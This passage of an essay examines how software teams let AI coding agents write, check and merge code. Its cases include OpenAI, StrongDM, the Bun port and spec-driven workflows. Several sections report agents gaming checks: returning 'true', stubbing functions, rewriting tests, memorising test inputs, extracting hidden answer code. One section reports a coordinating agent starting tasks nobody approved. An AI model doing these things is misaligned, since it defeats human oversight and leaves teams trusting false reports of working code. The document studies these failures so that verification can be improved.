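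Both answers are more convincing for recommendations that tighten a check than for those that loosen one. A team could let agents add tests freely but require a person to approve the removal or weakening of any test, which would stop the change to the input test. But the team can't just keep adding checks. Böckeler's limits on length led her agent to split the dashboard's interface into ever smaller pieces that passed long lists of values to one another, and Osmani removes rules that better models have made unnecessary. Someone who removes a rule needs to know which mistake it was meant to prevent. Osmani wants every line of an instruction file to trace back to a specific failure, and that record becomes more important once agents write the lines.

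## The case for letting agents validate and merge

Morris expects teams to reach this kind of autonomy in stages, and only for standard work. A few teams have started at the last stage instead. Their engineers decide what to build and judge the result, while agents write the code, check it and often merge it.

### Why cheap corrections might justify light merge gates

Like Morris, supporters of letting agents validate and merge code start from the fact that agents write code faster than people can inspect it. If a person has to review every change, adding agents mostly makes the review queue longer.

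Supporters also point out that mistakes have become quicker to fix. An agent that builds a feature in half an hour can often repair or remove it just as quickly, so letting a fault into the main codebase may do less harm than delaying every change to prevent it.

We can write this as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a fault a reviewer would catch, *H* the extra harm if someone finds that fault after the merge instead of before, and *R* the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. Review before merging pays for itself when

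*p* × *H* > *R*.

Suppose a review costs $30 and 2% of changes contain a fault that it would catch. Review is worthwhile only if the average fault does more than $1,500 of extra harm. At the invented shop, a misplaced button does far less. A fault that sends 2,000 customers a wrong invoice probably does more, even if an agent repairs the code in ten minutes, because someone still has to cancel the invoices and refund anyone who paid. The argument therefore holds only if mistakes are easy to undo for the people who use the software as well as for those who write it.

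Finally, supporters consider a running product better evidence than a diff, the list of changed lines that a reviewer reads. To check the invoice fix from its diff, a reviewer has to work out what will happen when a notification arrives twice, whereas someone with a running copy of the shop can send the notification twice and count the invoices.

### OpenAI's project without hand-written code

The fullest account of a team working this way is OpenAI's *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026). It describes a product whose engineers were not allowed to write any code. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025, and Codex, running on GPT-5, generated the initial structure, including the instruction file for agents.

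Five months later the repository held about a million lines, counting tests, documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The project began with three engineers and had seven by February 2026. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, and some outside testers had access to it. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

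Lopopolo said in an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been writing the code himself. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers broke the task into smaller pieces, asked which tool or instruction was missing, and had Codex add it.

For each change, an engineer describes the task, and Codex writes the code and opens a pull request. Codex reviews its own work, requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and revises until they all approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own pull requests.

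The reviewing agents' approval is limited evidence that the code is good. At first, the agent that wrote the code accepted every comment, so some changes were revised endlessly. The team then allowed it to reject or postpone feedback, and told the reviewing agents to favor merging and leave out minor problems. This stopped the endless revisions but also made approval easier to get. Agents reviewing one another may also miss the same problems.

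By April 2026, people on the team did most of their review after the merge. Lopopolo compares himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation, who can't follow every pull request and so reads a sample to see where people are struggling. He samples the agents' work to see where they need better instructions or tools.

The repository has few merge gates. If a test fails intermittently, the team often has the agent run it again instead of holding up the change. In Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that this would be irresponsible on a team that produced changes slowly.

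But the product is a desktop application, and merged changes reach users only after a person prepares a release and approves a short test of the main functions. This keeps *H* low, since a bad merge may only hamper the next agent's work. If the invented shop released every merge immediately, any mistake that passed the same light checks would reach its customers.

### How an agent reproduces a bug and checks the fix

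The team made it possible to start a separate copy of the application for each change so that agents could check their own work. Codex can click through that copy using Chrome's developer tools, take screenshots, and search its logs and performance measurements. Engineers can then set goals such as starting a service in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent can measure whether it has met them. A single run may last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

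Lopopolo lists the steps that Codex can now take from a single prompt. Applied to the double invoice, they would look like this:

1. The agent starts a private copy of the shop and checks its current state.
2. It sends the same payment notification twice, sees two invoices appear, and records a video of the failure.
3. It changes the code, restarts the shop and sends the notification twice again.
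4. It records a second video, in which only one invoice appears, and opens a pull request.
5. It answers comments from agents and people, repairs any failed build, and merges the change. It asks a person only if something requires judgment.

Seeing the failure first is valuable because a test that an agent runs only after its edit might have passed before the edit too. The two videos show that something changed, and the shop's billing manager could follow them without reading any code.

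However, the agent chooses what to reproduce. These videos leave out the customers who pressed the payment button twice, and look just as convincing without them. Someone who knew about those customers' complaints could ask for another video, but would have to look at the pull request before the agent merged it.

### The Friday clean-up and what replaced it

Codex copies patterns in the repository, including bad ones. If one agent writes a clumsy helper function, later agents may imitate it. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they could not keep up as the agents produced more code.

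The team replaced most of this work with written rules it calls "golden principles". For example, agents must use shared utilities instead of writing new helpers, and they must not guess the structure of incoming data. Background agents regularly search the code for violations, update a quality grade for each part of the product, and open small pull requests with repairs. Lopopolo says people can review most of these in under a minute, after which the pull requests merge automatically.

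According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a person gives each proposed clean-up a thumbs up or down, and the answer informs the next search. People therefore still direct the clean-up but no longer have to find each problem. In a minute, a reviewer can probably see that an agent has swapped one helper function for another, but probably won't notice that the two treat an empty value differently.

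The engineers can also lose track of their own system. Lopopolo told Latent Space that a colleague had replaced the tool agents used to control the application, and that he had been using the new one without knowing it. The team holds a 45-minute meeting every day to share what has changed. For seven people, that is more than five hours of working time a day, which should count against the time they save by not reading code.

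### What OpenAI's results leave open

Lopopolo gives no defect rate. To test whether faults can be corrected after merging with little effort or harm, we would need to know how many merged changes needed correcting, how long the faults went unnoticed and how they affected users in the meantime. He also has no comparison group, such as a similar team that used the same agents but reviewed every change before merging. The "tenth of the time" figure is the team's own estimate, and OpenAI sells Codex.

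He warns that Codex's ability to carry a feature from start to finish depends heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that others should not expect it without a similar investment. He also doesn't know how coherent the design of an entirely agent-written system will remain over several years. In the interview, he stressed that the team had started from scratch, so it had none of the old code and undocumented exceptions that most teams have to work around.

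In April 2026, three of his colleagues wrote in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) that most engineers could supervise only three to five agent sessions before switching between them became painful. The team then built Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task in the team's task list, restarts agents that crash, and brings the results to people for review. Some teams at OpenAI merged six times as many pull requests in their first three weeks with Symphony as they had before.

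The follow-up makes a similar argument that mistakes are easy to undo. The team can have an agent explore an uncertain idea and discard the result if nobody likes it, at a cost that Kotliarskyi and colleagues put near zero. If a reviewer rejects a pull request, Symphony can delete the whole attempt and start again. This is persuasive, but it concerns work that a person rejected before the merge, and it doesn't show that a fault is as easy to undo once other code or other people depend on it.

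Kotliarskyi and colleagues concede that some agents' output completely failed to do what was intended. Engineers still work directly with Codex on problems that are ambiguous or need strong judgment. Like the original article, the follow-up reports merged pull requests but no defect rate.

Tessl reports that output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per *week*, but Lopopolo's article gives the 3.5 as a *daily* figure. The daily figure must be right, because even seven engineers at 3.5 a week would have produced only about 540 pull requests in five months, far short of 1,500. Assuming a five-day week, output therefore rose about fourfold, not twentyfold as Tessl's figures imply.

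### StrongDM's scenarios

StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's systems. Its small AI team, founded in July 2025, goes further than OpenAI's by forbidding people to review code. Willison (2026), a developer who saw a demonstration, links this approach to the "Dark Factory" level of AI use, at which nobody looks at the code. StrongDM says people define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and its constraints, and agents do the rest.

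The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that agents took shortcuts such as writing code that always returned "true", which can pass a narrow test without doing the work. An agent can also rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match its code.

McCarthy's team therefore wrote scenarios, each describing a user's task from beginning to end. He compares them to a holdout set, the examples that researchers keep out of a model's training so they can test it on something new. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* states that StrongDM kept its scenarios hidden from the agents. McCarthy writes only that the scenarios are "often stored outside the codebase", and he doesn't say whether the coding agents can read them there.

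Hiding the text of the scenarios from the agents might not be enough. McCarthy writes that specifications and scenarios drive the agents until the software converges, so the agents presumably see some of the results. Each time an agent revises its code after failing a scenario, it learns a little about what that scenario requires. Researchers have the same problem when they test against one holdout set too often. A final set of scenarios that never influenced the code would be a better check, but McCarthy does not mention one.

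A language model judges the runs, and the team calculates a score it calls "satisfaction":

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed.

Scoring software by the share of runs that succeed makes sense when the software contains language models and may behave differently each time. The score is less reassuring for security software because it counts all failures equally. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, the score is 98% whether the failures are slow pages or dismissed employees who can still log in. McCarthy doesn't report what score the team requires or how many faults reached customers.

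To run scenarios quickly, the team built working imitations of six outside services, including Slack, Google Docs and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them and simulate failures that would be dangerous on the real services. If an imitation differs from the real service, though, the software may pass every scenario and still fail for a customer. McCarthy doesn't explain how the team checks the imitations.

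### The tests that judged Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and includes tools for building and testing it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days, with about 64 Claude agents working at once at the peak. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the job.

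Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. When the agents had to get the code to compile, some replaced broken functions with empty ones. He changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

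The final check was Bun's existing test suite. It is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so it can test what Bun does whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. Willison calls this a crucial enabling factor. On one version of Linux, the suite compared actual and expected results 1,386,826 times across 60,624 tests. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any test to make the port pass.

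He also merged the code himself. After every test had passed on all six platforms, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried out commands on his own machine before merging. He had read much of the Rust code alongside the Zig original. The Bun rewrite is therefore good evidence that agents can do a very large amount of checked work, but it doesn't show whether they should merge it unsupervised.

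The port still broke 19 things that are known to have worked before, all of which the team has fixed. In one case, a line of Zig both updated a list and checked the result. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of release builds, so the update ran only in the debug build that developers use to find faults. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit.

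Nineteen is low for a change of about a million lines, though it counts only what people had found by July. At that point, Bun's general users could still get the Rust version only as a preview. Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code.

### Where each standard of correctness came from

In all three projects, agents worked for long stretches without human approval, but the methods for checking whether the result was right were very different.

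| | OpenAI | StrongDM | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as correct | Acceptance criteria drawn from user feedback, and the team's written principles | Scenarios describing what users need | What the existing program already did |
| What checked it | Tests that Codex wrote, reviewing agents and the running application | A language model judging runs through the scenarios | A test suite already in use before the port |
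| Could the coding agents change the check? | Yes, they wrote the tests and the CI settings | Less easily, when the scenarios were outside the codebase | Sumner reports no skipped or deleted tests |
| Who merged | Often the agent | Not stated | Sumner |
| Faults reported | No count | No count | 19 known regressions |

Bun had the firmest standard because its agents had an earlier version to match and did not have to work out what the software should do. Few projects are like this. A new feature has no earlier version, and the same agent often writes both its code and its tests.

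A standard based on existing behaviour also preserves existing mistakes. The port copied an old counting error from the Zig code, and the error caused crashes once the lower limit on file names exposed it. If agents ported the invented shop in the same way, a customer who pressed the payment button twice would still get two invoices, and every test would pass.

StrongDM's method could catch that fault if someone thought to write a scenario with such a customer. OpenAI's team would probably hear about it from a user, turn the complaint into an acceptance criterion and have an agent fix the fault the same day. That seems acceptable for an internal tool with a few hundred users, but the shop would learn of the problem only after billing people twice.

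## Whether a goal can be written down well enough to check against

The agents that ported Bun had an existing program to match. Most tasks start from a sentence or two of instructions, and someone has to turn those into a standard before a reviewer, an automated check or another agent can judge the result.

### How a change can pass every check and still be wrong

Sometimes the request is ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a user who asks for code to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the code could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A language model will typically keep one copy. If it also writes the tests, they will all pass, even if the user wanted both 2s removed.

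Developers often keep some requirements in their heads instead of writing them down. *Expectation-Driven Development*, by the blogger a4al6a, gives the example of two people trying to book the last free slot at the same moment. One should get it and the other should get a clear refusal. A test that makes one booking at a time passes whether or not the code meets this requirement.

Agents may also build things that nobody requested. Testers have begun to use the term "intent validation" for checking that an agent built what the person asked for and nothing else. Ministry of Testing's *Intent Validation* places this step before functional testing, which checks whether the software works.

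An agent may also pass all the tests for its current task while breaking a rule in an older document (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*). Suppose a document sets logins to expire after 30 minutes, but the code allows 60. Either the agent ignored the document, or someone later chose 60 and forgot to update it. An automated comparison can find the mismatch, but a person has to decide which number is right.

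### Writing the specification first

Spec-driven development is meant to prevent such mistakes. A person and an agent write down the intended behaviour before any code exists, and the agent plans, codes and tests from that document. In *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), Piskala describes code as "the implementation detail of the specification". Teammates and later agents can read a specification saved in the repository, whereas instructions typed into a chat disappear when the session ends.

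The practice has spread quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, though one automated account produced 13,749 of those repositories. Developers first committed 92% of the files in 2026.

### A password reset, from a ticket and from a rule

*A loop needs a ground truth* (Panayotov, 2026) describes an agent that wrote its tests before its code, as Panayotov had intended, and reported that they all passed. But the agent had based the tests on a two-line ticket, so they checked the code only against its guess at what he wanted. Panayotov is an engineer at JUXT, the software company that makes Allium, a language for describing what a system should do.

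His example of an Allium rule concerns password resets. Suppose the invented shop has a ticket on the same subject that reads, "Password reset links never expire. Please fix." The ticket gives no time limit, so the agent picks 24 hours, writes a test that a link no longer works after 25 hours, and makes the test pass. If the shop's owner had wanted 30 minutes, someone who breaks into a customer's email the next morning may still be able to use the link.

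Panayotov's rule covers the token, the secret code inside the link. An active token's status must change to "expired" 30 minutes after the shop issues it. Allium generates a test from this rule, which checks that any token, whenever it was issued, is "expired" after 30 minutes.

| Question | With only the ticket | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do links expire? | Yes | Yes |
| After how long? | The agent guesses 24 hours | 30 minutes, in a setting the team can change |
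| Counted from when? | The agent guesses | From when the shop issues the token |
| Has a link expired at exactly 30 minutes? | Nobody considers it | Yes |
| Does the shop delete expired tokens? | The agent guesses | Still open |
| Does a new request cancel an older link? | Nobody considers it | Still open |

A machine writes the tests in both cases, but a person has answered the questions behind the rule. The rule still leaves gaps. Its test checks only the token's status, so it would pass even if the reset page ignored the status and accepted an expired token. Another rule would have to require the page to reject expired tokens.

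While drafting a specification, Allium asks a person about each decision. It interrupts the work only when the answer affects the next step, and saves other questions for the end. In Panayotov's sample run, it finishes with all 13 tests passing and then asks whether to delete expired tokens or keep them for audit. The agent may never edit a generated test to make it pass. If a test looks wrong, the person corrects the rule and Allium regenerates the test.

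Panayotov also imagines an agent that quietly limits how often a customer can request a reset. Every test passes because none covers this limit. Allium therefore has a separate step that compares the code with the specification and reports the extra behaviour, so a person can remove it or add it to the specification. Panayotov built the command that runs this process, and he gives no figures on how many mistakes it catches.

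### Approving a decision without making it

Panayotov sums up the division of work as "Drafting is delegable; deciding isn't." An agent can propose 30 minutes and word the rule, but it can't know whether the owner wants customers to have longer. Lahiri similarly writes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

Now suppose the owner approves the rule without reading it. The specification, the test and the passing result look the same as they would after careful thought, but the agent guessed the 30 minutes, just as it guessed the 24 hours. People can therefore delegate a decision by not reading it, and the passing test is then no longer evidence of what they wanted.

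People often seem to use specifications without reading them in full. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight who had built specification tools and 13 who only used them. Most of the users read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read every specification in full usually worked in organisations where product managers and engineers reviewed them together. The interviewees were volunteers, so the results can't show how common this is elsewhere, but people interested enough in specifications to discuss them for an hour probably read them more carefully than most.

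Long specifications make this worse. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to judge a sample of documents from 266 active projects. They estimate that 77.6% of specifications include details of how to build the software as well as what it should do. An owner who needs to approve a time limit may have to find it among the names of files and functions. They suggest putting the intended behaviour first and showing changes to the acceptance criteria separately.

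Even careful readers can miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Researchers found the gap with an automated method that alters correct answers and checks whether the specification rejects the altered ones.

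People may find it easier to judge examples than rules. TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several versions of a program and looks for an input for which they produce different outputs. It then asks the user whether one of those outputs is right. For example, it might ask whether the shared elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2. A user who answers "no" has decided that each shared element should appear only once, and TiCoder discards the versions that repeat elements.

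In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that participants judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The sample was small and the tasks were benchmark problems. TiCoder asks only about differences between the versions it has generated. If every version of the invoice fix overlooked customers who press the payment button twice, TiCoder would never ask about that case. Someone can also answer "yes" to every question, and a4al6a expects a reviewer who checks five items carefully to skim 50 and rubber-stamp 200.

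### A workflow with a gate at every stage

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the records of their six-stage Claude Code workflow, which was built to make people decide. The user has to approve each of the first four documents in words before the next stage begins, and a reviewing agent checks the work against a fixed list of defects for that stage.

| Stage | What happens | What the checks look for |
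|---|---|---|
| Decision record | The agent interviews the user, one question at a time, and records one decision and the rejected alternatives | Two decisions in one record, or a conflict with the project's recorded lessons |
| Specification | The agent researches the task and lists evidence for each technical claim | Unsupported claims, subjective acceptance criteria, missing decisions |
| Plan | The agent lists files, side effects and steps | Steps that nobody can verify, or an impossible order |
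| Tasks | The agent divides the plan into small tasks | Checks that can't run as written, or tasks that leave a decision open |
| Execution | A new agent does each task and may change only the files listed in it | Changes to files that no task listed |
| Archive | The agent files the documents and proposes lessons to keep | Whether the user approves each lesson |

A coordinating agent runs the execution stage. After each block of tasks, it compares the project's files with an earlier inventory. If it finds a change that no task declared, it should stop.

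Abdo and Brom analysed nine features in seven projects, which they ran themselves between 11 September and the end of October 2026. Four features were software, and the other five were books, research material and the paper itself. By the end, the agents had completed 288 of 581 planned tasks.

Reports from the reviewing agent survive for 20 documents in four projects. In its first review, the agent reported at least one defect serious enough to block approval in 15 of these documents, including every specification and task list. The most common blocking defects were technical claims without evidence, subjective acceptance criteria and checks that nobody could run as written. An agent's first draft of a goal therefore often seems too vague to test. However, nobody confirmed that the defects were real, and the reviewing agent listed defects in 106 of its 111 reports even though its instructions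 said to expect none most of the time.

The coordinating agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 file checks. Six came from a cloud-storage program, three from changes that Abdo and Brom had requested or authorised during the work, one from a build command, and one from a syntax check that an agent ran on its own initiative. The checks stopped the work only four times, three of them because of the storage program. The true count of undeclared changes is higher than 11 because the coordinating agent also recorded some as clean.

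The workflow required approval in words but left the coordinating agent to decide whether the words amounted to approval, so tasks could start without anyone's approval. In one incident, the agent asked Abdo and Brom whether to keep a book chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. They replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent treated this as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the coordinating agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. Abdo and Brom later had it undo the replacement.

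Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. They had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether the gates prevented any mistakes. Claude Code also did much of the analysis, using logs it had written.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, measures how much a set of tests can leave out. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to judge whether a model has fixed a real issue. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

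Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

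The maintainers rejected some changes because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some because they broke other code, and some because they didn't fix the issue. Changes that didn't fix the issue made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The tests for those issues had not covered what the person reporting the problem needed.

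METR does not claim the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the maintainers could not run the usual CI checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, had maintainers define what they would merge for each of 150 tasks (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). One task description required the agent to send every warning through a new function, but did not explain how to handle a warning of several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of such a warning and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but the change failed because a later edit to the function could send the two parts to different places.

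In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to a new version, so these figures are dated.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that passes only if the code contains a function with a particular name. The issue never mentioned that name, so many valid solutions fail.

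A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster. Nine produced no significant improvement or made the software slower. Of the 28 changes whose tests the researchers could compare, 17 came with tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests could not show an improvement.

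### How much to write down

A complete specification would have to cover every input, failure and interaction with older features. It would contain about as many decisions as the program itself, and someone would have to write it, read it and keep it up to date. Some of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that a specification for an existing system could grow larger than the code. One team reported on Reddit that working from specifications took about twice as long as prompting the agent directly and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge, and the team could not show that the code was any better. The FrontierCode maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, though much of that time went into making the grading reliable.

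The usual reply is that people need to specify only the decisions that would be hard to reverse, since the agent can guess the rest and the team can correct any wrong guesses later. Lahiri similarly recommends writing checks where different models would probably interpret the same request differently, and writing fuller specifications only where reliability matters more.

The time limit for the password reset is easy to reverse. If emails arrive late and customers complain, the team can change the setting to an hour. But deleting expired tokens can't be undone, and the shop may need those records to investigate a break-in. In Panayotov's sample run, Allium leaves the deletion question until the end because no other work depends on the answer. This does no harm as long as the code keeps the tokens in the meantime, but a team worried about irreversible mistakes would ask about deletion first.

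In practice, people often decide whether to write a specification by the size of the change instead. Most of the tool users who explained their choice to Agarwal and colleagues wrote specifications for large features and skipped them for small changes and bugs. Only some considered risk or the consequences of failure. The invoice fix needed only a few lines of code, so people with that habit would probably not have written a specification for it, even though it could send wrong bills to thousands of customers.

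Choosing by how hard a decision is to reverse is better, but someone has to notice that there is a decision to make. Nobody at the shop realised that "one payment, one invoice" settled what would happen to customers who pressed the button twice. A team could guard against this by listing sensitive actions in advance, such as sending bills, deleting records or changing who can log in, and requiring the agent to ask before it edits any code that performs them. The agent would then have had to ask the billing manager about the invoice fix, and the manager might have known about those customers.

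## Whether an agent can judge its own work

Suppose the billing manager has answered, and the issue now specifies one invoice per order paid in full, however many times the customer presses the button. The agent changes the code, writes some tests, runs them and reports that the bug is fixed. How much to trust that report depends largely on how the agent decided what the tests should expect.

A test needs an input and an expected result. Inputs are easy to produce, since a short program can generate thousands of orders. The expected result has to come from a test oracle, which is any source that tells a tester what the correct result is. The difficulty of finding one is called the test oracle problem. The agents that ported Bun could use the old program as their oracle. For the invoice fix, the best oracle is the billing manager, who knows what each customer owes. Without that knowledge,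 a tester can still check that the shop's software never crashes and that the lines of each invoice add up to its total, but software that passes both checks could still bill customers twice.

An agent rarely asks the manager what the result of each test should be. It works that out from the issue, the surrounding code and what similar software does. If it takes the expected result from the code it has just written, the test compares that code with itself and passes whether or not the code is right.

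### What a passing test shows

An imperfect test still provides some evidence. Its value depends mainly on how many changes are defective to begin with and how many of those pass the test.

In this invented example, a team's agents produce 1,000 changes, of which 30% are defective. Of the correct changes, 98% pass the tests, and the other 2% fail for an unrelated reason, such as a slow test server. The table compares a weak set of tests, which 60% of defective changes pass, with a strong set, which 15% pass.

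| Invented figures, per 1,000 changes | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes that pass | 686 of 700 | 686 of 700 |
| Defective changes that pass | 180 of 300 | 45 of 300 |
| All changes that pass | 866 | 731 |
| Chance of a defect after a pass | 180 ÷ 866 = 21% | 45 ÷ 731 = 6% |

In general, if *d* is the share of changes that are defective, *m* the share of defective changes that pass, and *c* the share of correct changes that pass, then

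chance of a defect after a pass = *dm* ÷ (*dm* + (1 − *d*)*c*).

The weak tests look better on a dashboard because 87% of changes pass them, while only 73% pass the strong ones. A better agent can make up for weak tests. If only 10% of its changes were defective, 6% of those that passed the weak tests would be defective, the same as with the strong tests above. On hard tasks where 60% of changes were defective, 48% of those that passed the weak tests would be defective.

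When an agent checks its own work, a defective change can get through in four main ways.

| What goes wrong | In the invoice fix | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests repeat the code's mistake | The code sends two invoices after a double press, and the test expects two | Deliberately recreating the customers' complaint |
| The agent changes the check, or satisfies it without solving the task | The agent rewrites the old instalment test so that its first repair passes | A protected copy of the old test, and hidden tests |
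| The agent reports success for a check that did not run | The shop crashes before the first test starts, and the agent reports a pass | A clean rerun in CI |
| The agent stops too early | The agent fixes card payments and forgets bank transfers | Hidden tests that cover every payment method |

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much faulty code misleads a model that writes tests for it. The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, small programming problems from three benchmarks. Each model received a description of the problem and either a correct or an incorrect solution, then wrote tests. The researchers counted a test as accurate if the correct solution passed it.

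Of the tests written with correct code in view, 73.9% were accurate, compared with 47.1% of those written with incorrect code in view. On one benchmark, when GPT-4 had seen the description and incorrect code, about 98% of its inaccurate tests had a wrong expected result, an instance of the oracle problem, and only 2% had an unsuitable input.

Models that saw only the description did almost as well as those that also saw correct code. So a team can avoid much of the damage by having an agent write the tests from the issue before any new code exists, as long as the issue gives the expected results.

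The researchers also tried 41 examples from real projects, this time without descriptions. Tests written from correct code detected 13.5% of the bugs, and tests written from incorrect code detected 7.1%. These examples are not typical, because the researchers started with 993 and kept only those for which the models had produced at least some correct tests.

The models were misled less by their own incorrect code, which lowered their accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, than by incorrect code from elsewhere, which lowered it by 17.1. All 11 models are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents. However, the researchers found no strong link between how well a model writes code and how well it resists being misled, so better coding alone may not have solved the problem.

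A team can check whether its tests would detect a mistake by making that mistake on purpose, which testers call seeding a fault. The mutation testing that Böckeler used on her dashboard automates this by making many small edits to the code. The share of seeded faults that the tests miss estimates *m* in the formula above.

Small edits can make a bad test look good, though. Suppose the shop's code sends two invoices after a double press, and the agent's test expects two. If a tool plants a fault that sends three, the test fails and is counted as detecting the fault, even though its expected result is wrong. The team would learn more by running the test on the shop's original code, which is known to bill these customers twice. The test passes there, so it can't be checking for the problem customers complained about. Huang and colleagues avoided artificial edits for a similar reason, since these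 can be very different from the mistakes models actually make.

The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied seeded faults in this more targeted way. She had tests checked by recreating particular failures and confirming that the tests caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She could apply this rule without reading the code, but she had to know which failures mattered.

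### Passing without solving the task

Agents can also pass a check by changing it or by satisfying it without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking, because models learn to code partly through training that rewards them when tests pass. An early measurement, ImpossibleBench (2025), used tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent that passes must have ignored the specification.

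More recent models still take shortcuts. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that, on 20 hard tasks, every model tested except Claude Opus 4.8 looked for an existing answer instead of working one out.

METR (2026) found in June that cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR was estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

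| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so the rate on ordinary work could be different. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that this did not change its conclusions. A software team whose system recorded only passes and failures would have gotten the highest figure, which is more than 20 times the lowest.

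*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. Agents built 30 programs, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. They could run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set checked the same features in combination and added no requirements. In the invented shop, the visible tests might check discount codes and instalments separately, while a hidden test would place an instalment order with a discount code.

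The agents, which included Codex and Claude Code, passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. On programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, with a program passing every visible test and no hidden one. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some.

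Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent clearly gamed the tests by producing a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler. But many programs failed because their features did not share data properly, which would also happen if an agent designed a program poorly without trying to game the tests. The gap measures how much passing the visible tests can mislead a team, whatever the cause.

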